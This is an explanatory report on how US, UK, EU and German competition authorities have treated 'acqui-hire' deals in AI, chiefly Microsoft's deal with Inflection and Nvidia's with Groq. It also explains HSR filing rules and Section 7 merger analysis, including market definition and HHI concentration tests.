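Microsoft told the CMA that it had no reason to buy Inflection outright because it already had its own chatbot, Copilot, and did not want a second one, Pi's users or another trademark. On the day of the announcement, Fortune (2024) suggested instead that Microsoft could not have bought Inflection without facing a regulatory challenge. Both explanations could be true. The CMA found that Microsoft's internal documents supported its account "to an extent" but that some pointed to additional motives. The CMA redacted those motives, so its decision does not settle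 whether Microsoft wanted to avoid a review.

### Why no filing was due

Microsoft bought no shares in Inflection, so the HSR Act required it to file only if it had acquired assets worth more than $119.5 million, the threshold at the time. The FTC's Premerger Notification Office, whose staff advise companies on the rules, had already considered most of the elements of such a deal.

In 2002 a professional services firm planned to hire partners from a competitor. It would pay the competitor, possibly more than $50 million in total, to release them from non-compete agreements, and would also receive non-exclusive software licences. FTC staff agreed that no filing was necessary, because an employer that waives such an agreement is not selling an asset. In a 2006 case a company offered more than $100 million to win a customer from its competitor and planned to hire the 18% to 25% of the competitor's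 employees who served that customer. FTC staff agreed with the company's lawyer that it was creating an asset, not acquiring one, and that the deal was not reportable "regardless of the amount of money involved".

The office has long treated non-exclusive licences the same way. A 2009 letter to FTC staff explains that the owner of the technology keeps the right to use it and so has not handed over an asset. The price therefore makes no difference, as HSF Kramer points out. Microsoft's licence, hiring and payment for the waiver added nothing to the value of assets acquired, and a loan is not a purchase of voting shares. So none of the $650 million counted towards the threshold, although it was more than five times as large.

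The CMA found that Microsoft had also acquired computing clusters or access to them, but it redacted the terms, so it is less certain whether these counted as assets. They would have if Microsoft bought the machines, but probably not if it took over rented capacity, because a lawyer's older letter to the FTC cites a staff position that a sublease is not an asset.

Microsoft's deal could have required notification if its licence had been exclusive. The FTC wrote in 2013 that an exclusive patent licence is "substantively the same as buying the patent", because the holder can keep everyone else, including the owner, from using the invention commercially. Drug companies have filed for such licences since the early 1980s. The 2013 rule made clear that they must file even when the licence covers only one medical use of a patent, or when the owner keeps the right to manufacture the drug for the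 licensee. If the owner and licensee share the rights, the licence is not exclusive and they do not have to file. The rule applies only to pharmaceuticals, but the FTC said that exclusive licences in other industries could also be reportable. FTC staff had taken the same view of an exclusive trademark licence in 2007.

This distinction works well for ordinary licences. A company that pays to use a database program hasn't bought the program, and thousands of other customers may license it too. The distinction works less well when the licensee also hires the people who make the technology. The CMA found that AI models and chatbots quickly become obsolete without continuing development, so existing intellectual property is unlikely to keep its competitive value without a team to improve it. Inflection could still license its models to anyone, but it had lost most of the people who might have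 built the next one.

HSF Kramer accepts that a licence can be non-exclusive in name only, for example if the owner shuts down after granting it. This would have been difficult to argue about Inflection, which kept operating and offered its model to other customers, including through Microsoft's cloud. The avoidance rule would be similarly difficult to apply, because the government would have to show that the deal was in substance an acquisition the Act covers.

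The staff letters, however, are informal advice that does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position. Neither covered a case in which almost an entire company moved to a competitor at once. In the 2006 case, the company losing staff would have kept at least three-quarters of its employees and several other long-term contracts. The FTC also noted in its 2013 rule on drug patents that "asset" has a "much broader" meaning in the Clayton Act generally than in that rule. It could therefore have argued that a team, its know-how and a licence together make up an asset. Microsoft could have replied, with some justification, that it had relied on advice the FTC had published for years.

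### The FTC's inquiry

In June 2024, after the deal, the Wall Street Journal reported that the FTC had subpoenaed both companies for documents going back two years. According to Redmond Channel Partner (2024), a trade publication that summarised the report, the FTC wanted to know whether Microsoft had designed the deal to gain control of Inflection while avoiding a review. Microsoft told Neowin (*The FTC has reportedly started an antitrust probe of Microsoft's deal*) that it was confident it had met its HSR obligations. It said the agreements had let it build a team to improve Copilot while Inflection continued as an independent business.

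Quartz's *Microsoft's weird Inflection AI deal is now in the antitrust spotlight* quotes Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, as saying that partnerships of this kind between small and large firms "should be applauded" because combining their technologies may lead to better products. This is a reasonable defence of partnerships in which both firms keep developing the technology, but it fits Inflection less well because most of the people who had built its technology left.

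The FTC doesn't appear to have announced whether it closed the Inflection inquiry or what it concluded. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), published in late November, reports that US enforcers "have not yet taken action" over acqui-hires.

### The same facts in London, Brussels and Bonn

Outside the United States, officials spent less time on whether each contract was an asset and more on what the contracts did together.

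| Authority | Did it consider the deal a merger? | Could it review the deal? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC (US) | No published view | Yes, but without advance notice | No action announced |
| CMA (UK) | Yes | Yes | Cleared in September 2024 |
| European Commission | Yes | No, after a court ruling | No decision |
| Bundeskartellamt (Germany) | Yes | No, too little activity in Germany | Proceedings dropped in November 2024 |

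#### The UK finds an enterprise

CMA staff who watch for unreported mergers noticed the deal themselves, and the CMA had asked Microsoft for information by 22 March, three days after the announcement. UK merger law applies when two "enterprises" cease to be distinct, and it defines an enterprise as "the activities, or part of the activities, of a business". The CMA therefore did not have to find that Microsoft had bought a company or even property.

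The UK's Competition and Markets Authority had to show that Microsoft had acquired an enterprise, not just "bare assets". The UK Supreme Court explained this distinction in 2015, in a case about the ferry operator SeaFrance. A buyer acquires an enterprise if the assets are worth more together because the previous owner had been using them together, and if some of that owner's activity continues under the buyer. A buyer that gets only what it could have obtained by hiring people and buying equipment on the open market has acquired bare assets.

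Microsoft argued that it had simply hired people. Each employee chose to resign and accept an individual offer, no offer depended on how many colleagues accepted, and some people stayed at Inflection or went elsewhere. Microsoft said it took the licence so that the new staff could use what they knew without being sued. Inflection still owned Pi and could do as it liked with it, while the staff who moved worked on Copilot.

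The CMA gave more weight to the result. Microsoft had gained a team with shared know-how, existing projects and habits of working together, which it could not have assembled by recruiting strangers. The team continued Inflection's work on consumer AI products at Microsoft. The job offers were also not wholly separate from one another, because Microsoft made them only after Inflection signed the waiver. The CMA concluded that the team and its know-how were enough to count as an enterprise even without the licence, though the licence strengthened the case. The transition agreement also counts against Microsoft's description of the deal as ordinary recruitment, since employers who lose a few engineers do not usually need to borrow them back to keep operating.

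Inflection's UK sales were too low to trigger a review, so the CMA relied on the 25% share test. It estimated the combined UK share at 60% to 70%, of which Pi contributed no more than 5%, based on visits to chatbot websites in February 2024. The combined share includes OpenAI's ChatGPT because the CMA treated OpenAI as part of Microsoft for this purpose. Website visits leave out people who use an app, but the law gives the CMA wide discretion over how to measure the share.

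The CMA then cleared the deal on 4 September 2024 because it saw no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition. Pi had very few UK users and had not managed to increase or sustain that number. Its general abilities were broadly comparable to those of many competitors, which did not regard its emotional intelligence as a serious threat and could copy the features if customers came to value them. Inflection's plan to supply models to businesses was at an early stage, and none of the potential customers the CMA heard from saw anything that made its models more attractive than those of established suppliers.

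Although the CMA cleared the deal, its reasoning on jurisdiction worried some lawyers. Ronan Scanlan of the law firm Steptoe said a "vast number of companies" might have to assess whether hiring people could count as a merger, according to Steptoe's *Global Competition Review Quotes Ronan Scanlan on CMA's Decision to Clear Microsoft/Inflection* (2024). The CMA's test would not cover a company that recruits a few engineers from several competitors, but it sets no number of hires at which recruitment becomes a merger. A firm planning to hire a competitor's whole research group would have good reason to ask for advice.

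#### The European Commission loses its route

The deal fell below the EU's sales-based notification thresholds, and nobody had notified it in a member state. The Commission hoped to review it under Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, which lets member states refer mergers to the Commission. In July 2024 the Commission decided that the deal met the conditions for a referral and invited requests, and seven countries responded.

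On 3 September the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the purchase of GRAIL, a cancer-test developer, by Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines. The court held that the Commission could not accept referrals from countries that had no power to review a merger under their own laws. Wilson Sonsini's *European Antitrust Bimonthly Bulletin* (2024) explains that this ended the Commission's policy of accepting such referrals. All seven countries withdrew their requests about Inflection.

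The Commission nevertheless described the deal as a "concentration", the EU's legal term for a merger, in its statement of 18 September (republished in full by IEU Monitoring, 2024). In the Commission's view, Microsoft had acquired everything it needed to take over Inflection's position in AI models and chatbots. The Commission also reasoned that the market had changed structurally because Inflection had announced it was changing its line of business. Because the Commission took no decision, it never tested that view in a full investigation or defended it in court.

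The Dutch authority, the ACM, had asked for a referral because it feared that Microsoft had removed an innovative newcomer. ACM's *European Court of Justice takes away opportunity to assess acquisition by Microsoft* cites Pi's rapid growth in users as a sign of the start-up's success, but the CMA had found from usage data that Pi could not sustain its numbers. The ACM said only that the effects needed investigating, and the CMA's evidence suggests that an investigation might well have eased its concern. The ACM asked for a power to call in deals below the notification thresholds when they look harmful, which would also let it refer them to the European Commission again.

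#### Germany has the right test but too few users

With the Commission out of the case, Germany's Bundeskartellamt had to decide whether to review the deal itself. It examined Microsoft's contracts with Inflection and Inflection's shareholders. The Bundeskartellamt's *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024) concludes that hiring the workforce, together with the agreements on financing and intellectual property, amounted to a de facto takeover.

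Inflection's sales in Germany were too low for the ordinary merger control test. According to Clifford Chance's *Taking over employees can be subject to merger control* (2024), the German competition authority presumably counted the whole company's sales, because it considered that the staff Microsoft hired and its agreements with Inflection made up all of Inflection's competitive potential. Germany also has a second test, for young companies that are valuable before they sell much, which applies when the price exceeds €400 million and the target has substantial operations in Germany. Microsoft had paid enough, but the authority decided that Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had too few German users and discontinued its proceedings.

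The German and American rules both depend on price, but they gave opposite results for Microsoft's payment. Germany counted the whole payment because its authority had already decided that the package was a takeover. The HSR rules count a payment only if it buys something the Act covers. An American test based on total payment would easily have covered the Inflection deal, and Inflection, as an American company, would have met any requirement for local activity.

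Noerr's *Aqui-hire* reports that Andreas Mundt, the Bundeskartellamt's president, proposed lowering the German test's price threshold to €300 million and counting a target's potential or future operations in Germany. The lower threshold would have made no difference to the Inflection deal. Counting future operations might have, but companies would find it harder to predict whether they had to file. A call-in power like the one the ACM wants has the same drawback, since companies can't know in advance which deals an authority will choose to review.

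The Court of Justice confirmed in the earlier Towercast case that EU authorities can also act outside merger law, by treating a purchase below the merger thresholds as an abuse of a dominant position. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Microsoft/Inflection* (2025) suggests that this could become an important tool against acqui-hires. This approach applies only to buyers that already dominate a market, so it would not cover a wealthy newcomer.

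### When the staff have already moved

Only the CMA published an assessment of the deal's effect on competition. It looked at the development and supply of chatbots and AI models worldwide, so its findings are also relevant to the United States. They suggest that the lack of a US review did not allow a harmful merger, although the FTC may have gathered evidence that it has not published.

The CMA opened its formal investigation on 16 July, nearly four months after the deal was announced, partly because it had stopped the clock for about a month when the companies failed to answer its demands for information properly. By then the former Inflection staff were working on Copilot. If the CMA had found serious harm, it could not have ordered them to rejoin Inflection the way it could order a company to sell a factory. In such cases an authority might require the buyer to license technology or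 release people from restrictions on where they work, and hope that a competitor could rebuild the team. Advance notice therefore matters more for an acqui-hire than for most purchases, but acqui-hires are among the deals least likely to require it under American rules.

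## Are acqui-hires now being brought under review?

US enforcers have begun to investigate acqui-hires, but by early December 2026 no inquiry had led to a public case. The largest deal under investigation is between Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, and Groq, a start-up that designed its own chips. It was worth up to $20 billion, about thirty times what Microsoft reportedly paid in the Inflection deal.

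### The deals after Inflection

*When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger* (Fridman, 2026) describes the deals that large technology companies made up to July 2025 and notes that the companies acted as if the HSR Act did not apply. In February, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) published a letter from three Democratic senators that gives more details, including inquiries known by then.

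| Deal | Date | Reported payment | What the buyer got | HSR filing | Known US inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Adept | June 2024 | Undisclosed | Licence, founders, nearly two-thirds of staff | No | FTC, informal |
| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Licence, founders, 30 employees | No | DOJ, reported in May 2025 |
| Amazon and Covariant | August 2024 | $380 million | Licence, founders, about a quarter of staff | No | None known |
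| Meta and Scale AI | June 2025 | $14.3 billion | 49% of the company, chief executive, some engineers | Not known; normally due if the shares carried votes | None known |
| Google and Windsurf | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Licence, two founders, research staff | No | None known |
| Nvidia and Groq | December 2025 | $17 billion, plus $3 billion in stock for staff | Licence, founder, president, most engineers | No | DOJ, reported in September 2026 |

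Meta's deal with Scale AI, which labels data for training AI models, differs from the others because Meta bought part of the company and, according to Fridman, took no licence. The FTC staff's view that non-exclusive licences are not assets therefore does not affect whether Meta had to file, which depended on whether the shares carried voting rights.

Although the stake did not bring control, it led Google, Scale's largest customer, and many others to cut ties because they saw Scale as part of a competitor. Within weeks Scale dismissed 200 employees and ended its work with 500 contractors, according to the senators' letter. Other labelling companies could take over the lost work, so competition did not necessarily suffer. But AI developers had one fewer supplier independent of their rivals.

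OpenAI tried to buy all of Windsurf, which makes an AI coding assistant, at a $3 billion valuation. After the deal failed, Google hired Windsurf's founders and licensed its technology, and Cognition AI, another start-up, bought what was left.

### Nvidia and Groq

Jonathan Ross, an engineer who had worked on Google's AI chips, founded Groq in 2016. Its chips specialise in inference (running a trained model to produce answers), which Nvidia's general-purpose chips also do. Investors valued Groq at $6.9 billion in September 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal*.

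On 24 December 2025 Nvidia announced that it had taken a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology. Ross, Groq's president Sunny Madra and most of the engineers moved to Nvidia. Shannon (2026), in *Reverse Acqui-Hires and the Quiet Consolidation of Big Tech*, puts the share of engineers at roughly 80%, while two former Groq engineers allege in a lawsuit that Nvidia hired nearly the whole team. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told his staff that "we are not acquiring Groq as a company."

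Press reports give the price of Nvidia's deal with Groq as $17 billion, as CNA does, or $20 billion. Nvidia agreed to pay $17 billion for the licence, $13 billion of it at closing and the rest within a year. The $20 billion figure also includes $3 billion of Nvidia stock set aside for the Groq employees it hired.

In its annual report, Nvidia valued the technology at $2.5 billion and recorded another $14.4 billion as goodwill, which it attributed mainly to the workforce and the future development of the technology. Goodwill is what remains of a purchase price after a company has valued each identifiable thing it bought, and US accounting rules allow companies to record it only when they acquire a business. Nvidia therefore accounted for the deal as the purchase of a business, although it also stated that it had bought no shares, existing products or customer contracts.

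Groq is still operating. It sells cloud computing for AI from 13 data centres, and it raised $650 million in June 2026 and another $350 million in August, at a valuation of $3.5 billion. Nvidia planned to take part in the August round. But Groq has stopped designing chips, according to a Financial Times report that Tom's Hardware cites. Groq, which used to offer an alternative to Nvidia's chips, is now a customer, installing Nvidia systems based on the technology it licensed to Nvidia.

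Shortly after the announcement, the DOJ opened an investigation into whether Nvidia had tried to avoid antitrust scrutiny, and sent the company a formal demand for information. The New York Times reported this in September 2026, citing two people with knowledge of the inquiry, and The Indian Express carried the account. The two people said the DOJ might fine Nvidia if it found fault, but would probably not require the companies to undo the deal. It might also find no wrongdoing. An Nvidia spokesperson called the deal "a prime example of the American system working as designed". No outcome was public by early December.

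The talk of a fine suggests a case under the HSR Act, in which the government would have to show that the companies should have filed, but not that the deal harmed competition. At the maximum daily penalty, a violation lasting from 24 December 2025 to 5 December 2026 would cost each company about $18 million, or 0.1% of the licence fee, and Nvidia would keep the engineers. A company planning a similar deal might accept a fine of that size to move quickly. A settlement or ruling that such deals are reportable would matter more, because later buyers could no longer say they had relied on FTC staff's advice.

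On 2 October, the two former engineers sued Groq's former directors in Delaware, where the company was incorporated. They argue that the licence and the hiring together amounted to a sale of substantially all of Groq's assets, which requires a shareholder vote under Delaware law. The National Law Review's *Nvidia-Groq’s “It’s Really Not a Merger” Business Deal Draws Delaware Fiduciary-Duty Suit* describes their other claims, including that insiders got better terms than ordinary shareholders. Groq calls the suit meritless, and the plaintiffs concede that no Delaware decision has directly answered their main question.

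The plaintiffs allege that Groq had to pay tax on the licence fee before its shareholders received anything, and that this extra layer of tax cost about $3.5 billion. If that is right, the companies must have had a strong reason to choose a licence over a sale of shares, and avoiding months of merger review is an obvious candidate. Under FTC staff's test for the avoidance rule, that motive would make the structure an avoidance device. Nvidia could answer that it didn't want Groq's data centres or its liabilities. The lawsuit may produce documents that show why the companies chose a licence.

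### What officials and senators have said

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, told Bloomberg in January 2026 that the agency was starting to examine whether companies structure acqui-hires to escape the filing rules. WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* reports that he said there could be no "one-size-fits-all rule" for when an acqui-hire is reportable but that the FTC might issue guidance in the coming months. He partly excused the companies, saying they had avoided review "because the Biden Administration was trying to block all deals", according to American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*.

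In March, Omeed Assefi, acting head of the DOJ's Antitrust Division, said that apparent attempts to avoid merger review were "more of a red flag" to him than going through that review. He said companies should be willing to take part because the DOJ could then resolve any concerns quickly, Godoy reported for Reuters.

The same month, a senior FTC staffer went further, saying the deals clearly amount to acquisitions of assets covered by antitrust law (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Official Says 'Reverse Acquihires' Come With 'Risk'*). A week later, the agency's top antitrust official said they appeared designed solely to avoid reporting requirements (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*).

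These statements appear to conflict with more than twenty years of informal advice from FTC staff that companies need not report hiring and non-exclusive licences. The two are compatible if the staffer meant assets in the sense of Section 7, which the FTC has said is much broader. But a speech doesn't withdraw the advice, and if the government sued a company for not filing, the company could argue that it had no fair warning.

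Senators have pressed the agencies since July 2024, when Warren, Ron Wyden and Peter Welch wrote to them about Amazon's deal with Adept. According to Warren's office, that letter prompted the FTC's informal inquiry. In February 2026 Warren, Wyden and Richard Blumenthal asked the agencies to scrutinise the newer deals and to block or reverse any that broke the law. Warren and Blumenthal asked Huang in a 19 March letter whether Nvidia had structured the Groq deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny.

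The outgoing head of the European Commission's competition department reportedly encouraged member states in August 2025 to refer acqui-hires that fall below the EU thresholds. Since the GRAIL ruling, which ended the Inflection referral, a member state can refer such a deal only if it can review the deal under its own laws.

### Are these mergers in all but name?

When a company hires a start-up's engineers and also pays the start-up a licence fee, Hutchinson (2026), in the Harvard Business Law Review, calls the deal a "pracquisition", because it is practically an acquisition. Much of the evidence for this view is the payment to the start-up, since a company that only wanted the engineers could have spent all the money on their salaries. Broughman, Wansley and Weinstein (2025) describe the payment as nominally a licence fee but really a way to pay off the start-up's investors.

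Fridman compares the fees with those for ordinary licences. Deals to license data for AI have cost between $500,000 and $50 million a year since 2020, and as of 2018 the largest upfront payment for a blockbuster drug licence was $240 million. Google paid $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence to Windsurf's technology. Fridman acknowledges that the comparison is rough, because a data licence isn't a licence to software or chip designs. Nvidia's accounts are better evidence, since in them the company assigned only about 15% of the Groq payment to the technology.

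The other half of the argument is that the company left behind stops competing. Shannon, writing for the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, thinks Groq may be unable to innovate or grow enough to challenge Nvidia without its core engineers. The report that Groq has abandoned chip design supports this. Inflection also changed its business after Microsoft hired its staff. But its chatbot had been struggling, so not every start-up that changes course was about to become a serious rival.

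Critics of stronger enforcement reply that the engineers chose to move. Employers who offer higher pay are competing for workers, which antitrust law normally encourages. American Action Forum, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, notes that if the employees are free to leave, it could be difficult to argue that consumers suffer. It suggests that the agencies look closely at restrictions in the new contracts, such as non-compete agreements. The argument is strongest for an engineer who answers a job advertisement, and weaker when the buyer pays the old employer billions of dollars as part of the same arrangement, since that employer might otherwise have made a counter-offer or sued.

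Mark Meador, an FTC commissioner, worries that large companies may hire people mainly to keep competitors from getting them, which he calls "buy and kill, but for ultra-skilled labor". Nvidia does not seem to have done this with Groq, because it had a product based on Groq's technology in production by August 2026. Hiring can also reduce competition between employers. If a few companies employ most of the people who can build advanced models, the remaining engineers have fewer places to go and new start-ups have fewer people to recruit. ProMarket's *Reverse Acquihires* presents Hannah Pittock's argument that antitrust is out of date in treating hiring as a harmless contract between a worker and an employer.

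The licence is another point of dispute. HSF Kramer stresses that Groq can still use its technology and license it to others. Warren and Blumenthal answer that the technology is worth much less to another licensee now that the people who would have improved it work for Nvidia. According to the lawsuit, Groq's board approached 36 parties after the deal, and none made a compelling offer for what remained. The board was seeking bidders for the rest of the company, so this doesn't prove that nobody wanted a licence, but it suggests that the freedom to grant one had limited value.

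Founders and investors also need a way to sell their companies. Vanderbilt Law School's *The Impact of Antitrust Enforcement on Startup Exits* counts 14 government challenges to purchases of start-ups between 2020 and 2023, compared with three between 2012 and 2019. Companies that expected a challenge had reason to look for another kind of deal. Ferguson's explanation fits the 2024 deals, but Meta, Google and Nvidia made theirs after the Biden administration left office. Large technology companies may still have expected scrutiny, or they may have come to like the speed of these deals.

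Acqui-hires also replace a sale unevenly for investors and employees. Accel, an early investor in Scale AI, expected $2.5 billion from Meta's deal, while Adept's backers only got their money back. Employees whom the buyer does not hire may be left with worthless shares. Groq's staff seem to have fared better, since early reports said that those who stayed would get cash for their vested shares and an interest in the continuing company.

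Fridman replies to most of these objections that a review is not a ban, and that the agencies could hear about the benefits before the staff had moved. It is uncertain how long a review would delay a deal. Most deals worth more than $10 billion go through without a Second Request, but a dominant buyer acquiring a possible rival would be more likely to receive one, and a start-up's engineers might accept other offers during a long investigation.

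Shannon suggests that the government could use the avoidance rule, while HSF Kramer argues that acqui-hires have none of the features of past avoidance cases. Even if the rule applies, the government has to apply the HSR Act to the substance of the deal. If that substance is a group of people changing jobs, together with a non-exclusive licence, the Act covers the deal only if the combination counts as an acquisition of "assets".

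### Can a team and its know-how be an asset?

The HSR Act and Section 7 both apply to acquisitions of assets, but neither defines "assets." Fridman argues that the term includes know-how and business information. On this view, employees are the means of transferring that knowledge from one company to another, not assets themselves.

Fridman relies mainly on settlements in which the government let a merger proceed if the companies sold part of the business to preserve competition. Such settlements often list know-how among the assets to be sold. One in 2019, involving the food distributor US Foods, defined business information to include the "unwritten knowledge of employees". Fridman reasons that if a company can sell know-how under a settlement, another company can acquire it in a deal. FTC staff also agreed in 1990 that the HSR Act covered a purchase of intangible assets alone, including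 trade secrets, know-how and goodwill.

The settlements are weaker evidence than they appear, because companies accept their definitions to end a case, and a judge who approves one isn't interpreting the statute. The know-how they cover also usually comes with a business, including its brands, contracts and equipment. Part of what an engineer knows is general skill, which no employer owns and the engineer can take anywhere, but a company owns its trade secrets and can license them. Fridman's argument would therefore be strongest if it rested on the licence and the promise not to sue, because in those agreements the start-up itself gives something up.

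Older cases allow a broad reading of Section 7. In 1960 a federal court in New York wrote that "acquire" and "assets" in that section are "generic, imprecise terms" and that the test is a practical one. It added that how a company treats an item in its books is some evidence, but not conclusive evidence, of whether the item is an asset. The court was considering things that bookkeepers might leave out, but its reasoning would also let the government cite the $14.4 billion of goodwill in Nvidia's accounts as evidence.

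The agencies' 2017 licensing guidelines support the same conclusion, since they apply merger analysis to a nominally non-exclusive licence if it is exclusive in fact, or if in substance it transfers intellectual property and raises the same concern as a merger. Fridman thinks relying on the licence alone would be a mistake, because the parties could relabel the payment. Inflection reportedly received $620 million for its licence and $30 million for agreeing not to sue, but the companies did not have to divide the money that way.

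A broad reading is easier to defend under Section 7 than under the HSR Act. In a Section 7 case, a court can look at all the facts of a deal afterwards, and a company doesn't owe daily penalties for misjudging whether the statute applied. Under the HSR Act, a company must know before closing whether it has to file, and the term "know-how" gives it little guidance. Fridman accepts that the agencies would need clear, narrow rules and suggests considering the payment, the share of staff who move, and whether the buyer takes over the start-up's business.

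Courts would also be less deferential to a new rule. The FTC successfully defended its rule on drug patents in 2015 partly because judges then deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, so the FTC would have to persuade a court that its reading of "assets" was the best one.

If Section 7 applies, the government must still show that the deal may substantially lessen competition. NAAG suggests looking at the start-up's product plans, how customers and investors rated it, what the companies wrote about it internally, and whether it kept enough people, technology and money to continue on its earlier path. Groq kept its technology and has raised plenty of money, but it lost the engineers who would have designed its next chips. Nvidia could reply that it brought those chips to market faster than Groq could have alone.

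An acqui-hire is less useful when the buyer also needs the target's factories. Nvidia could take over most of Groq's chip design without buying the company because Groq relied on other firms to manufacture its chips. An AI lab founder who wanted to take over a maker of electrical transformers could also hire its engineers and license its designs without filing, but would still need somewhere to build the transformers. Buying the factories would be an ordinary asset purchase, which the founder would have to report if it exceeded the HSR thresholds and no exemption applied.

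## What must the government prove to stop an acquisition?

If the founder of the AI lab reported the $400 million purchase of the transformer maker, an agency that wanted to block it would have to win under Section 7 of the Clayton Act. Section 7 forbids an acquisition whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly" in "any line of commerce". It covers purchases of shares and of assets, though the meaning of "assets" is disputed in the case of acqui-hires.

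In *Brown Shoe* (1962), the Supreme Court read "may be" in Section 7 of the Clayton Act to mean that the government must show a probable loss of competition, not a certain one. A "line of commerce" is a market, so the government must also identify the market where the loss would occur. Concern about how much one person owns across the whole economy is not enough.

### Shares, presumptions and rebuttal

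Courts generally follow the steps that a federal appeals court set out in *United States v. Baker Hughes* (1990). The government first shows that the merger would greatly increase concentration in a defined market. The court then presumes that the merger is illegal, and the companies must produce evidence that the market shares overstate the danger to competition. If they do, the government must offer further proof of harm. The government bears the burden of persuading the judge throughout.

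To define a market, economists ask whether a single company that controlled every product in a proposed group could profitably raise prices a little, usually by 5%. A company that made all large grid transformers could do so if utilities had nothing else to buy, and those transformers would then be a market. If enough utilities would refurbish old units instead to make the increase unprofitable, refurbishing belongs in the market too. Judges also look at practical signs, such as whether a product has distinct uses, customers and prices.

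The market definition can decide a case. In 2020 the FTC sued Facebook's owner, Meta, over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. The agency placed Facebook and Instagram in a market for sharing with friends, where they competed only with Snapchat and a small app called MeWe. Judge James Boasberg added TikTok and YouTube, after considering evidence such as what people did when Meta's apps went down for several hours in 2021. This reduced Meta's share of the time people spent on these apps to about 30%, and Meta won the case, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025).

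The agencies measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of squared market shares, which Wollmann used in his dialysis study. When two firms with shares *a* and *b* merge, (*a* + *b*)² replaces *a*² + *b*² in the sum, so the index rises by 2*ab*. If a firm with 24% of the market buys one with 12%, the index rises by 2 × 24 × 12, or 576. In the table, four other firms have 16% each.

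| Deal | HHI before | HHI after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm with 24% buys the firm with 12% | 1,744 | 2,320 | 576 |
| An outsider with no share buys the firm with 24% | 1,744 | 1,744 | 0 |

Under their 2023 Merger Guidelines, the FTC and the DOJ presume harm if a deal would raise the index by more than 100 and either leave it above 1,800 or give the merged firm more than 30% of the market. The merger of the two competitors meets both tests. The outsider's purchase meets neither because it would not change the index. This would be true even if the target already had the whole market, since the index would be 10,000 before and after.

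Companies can rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that new competitors would soon enter, or that the merger would produce savings that benefit customers and that the companies could not achieve separately. A founder who already had a share of the market could have trouble meeting that last condition, because the savings would not depend on the purchase if the AI lab could sell its software to the transformer maker. A founder who starts with no share faces no presumption, so doesn't have to prove any savings.

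The agencies sometimes prefer a buyer from outside the local market. In November 2025 OhioHealth, a chain of 16 hospitals, planned to buy Fairfield Medical Center, a struggling local competitor. A company can defend a harmful merger by showing that the target would otherwise fail and has no less harmful buyer. FTC staff doubted that Fairfield had searched widely enough for one and pressed it to look again. In September 2026 Fairfield went to Adena Health, which had no hospital in the area, according to Mondaq's *Lessons From a Failing Firm*. By the same reasoning, if a strategic manufacturer were failing, a founder with plenty of money and no competing factory would look like a better buyer than a competitor.

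The FTC is also changing where it brings its cases. It has traditionally asked a federal judge to block a merger temporarily, then tried the case before its own administrative judge. Andrew Ferguson, its chair, prefers to seek a permanent injunction in federal court, which requires stronger proof, according to Mondaq's *Merger Enforcement Under Trump 2.0*. Law360's *FTC's Ferguson* reported that by September 2026 he was warning companies that resisting the change could make "your life more difficult". The DOJ already seeks permanent injunctions in federal court. The higher standard matters little when two large rivals merge and their market shares are strong evidence of harm, but it makes a case that relies on an untested theory about a buyer from outside the market riskier to bring.

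### Do the 2023 Merger Guidelines still stand?

The 2023 Merger Guidelines remain in effect. The Biden administration issued them in December 2023, and many people expected the Trump administration to withdraw them, but the leaders of the FTC and DOJ kept them in February 2025. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson argued that the agencies "should prize stability and disfavor wholesale rescission" (JD Supra, *2023 Merger Guidelines Continue in Effect*). In January 2026, FTC lawyer Michael Franchak said the guidelines were helping the agency assess AI mergers because the field is so volatile (Brown 2026, *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals*). Lawyers still treated them as the agencies' framework in October. The DOJ's antitrust post has been vacant since June, and a new chief could take a different view.

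The 2023 Merger Guidelines matter for outside buyers because they revived or added several theories that don't depend on overlapping market shares, but they do not bind judges. Quillian and Nabili (2025), in *Considering Judicial Treatment Of The 2023 Merger Guidelines*, found that courts had cited the guidelines almost entirely for points that earlier versions also contained. The agencies had not challenged any deal on the more aggressive new theories since the guidelines were finished.

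Courts had not tested the lower concentration thresholds in the 2023 guidelines. Every merger in which a judge cited them would also have exceeded the 2010 thresholds, which required an index above 2,500 and a rise of more than 200. In the FTC's case against the handbag company Tapestry, for instance, the agency's expert put the index at 3,646 after a rise of 1,499. The merger of the firms with 24% and 12% exceeds the 2023 thresholds but not the 2010 ones, so a challenge to it would test whether courts accept the lower thresholds.

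### Cutting off suppliers or customers

A buyer with no share of the target's market may still sell something that the target's competitors need. After the acquisition, it could refuse to supply them, charge them more or give them worse service, so that customers move to the target. Lawyers call this foreclosure. It can also shut out the buyer's own competitors, if the target favors the buyer as a supplier. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled against the chemical company du Pont, which held 23% of General Motors and sold it paint and fabrics, because the stake gave du Pont an advantage over other suppliers.

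Agencies and courts now ask whether the merged company would have both the ability and the incentive to foreclose competitors. Suppose the AI lab earns $40 million a year from selling design software to the transformer maker's competitors. If those competitors could switch to another lab's model, cutting them off would achieve little. If they couldn't, the founder would still lose the $40 million. At a profit of $2 million per transformer order, the transformer maker would need to win more than 20 extra orders a year for the founder to gain from cutting them off.

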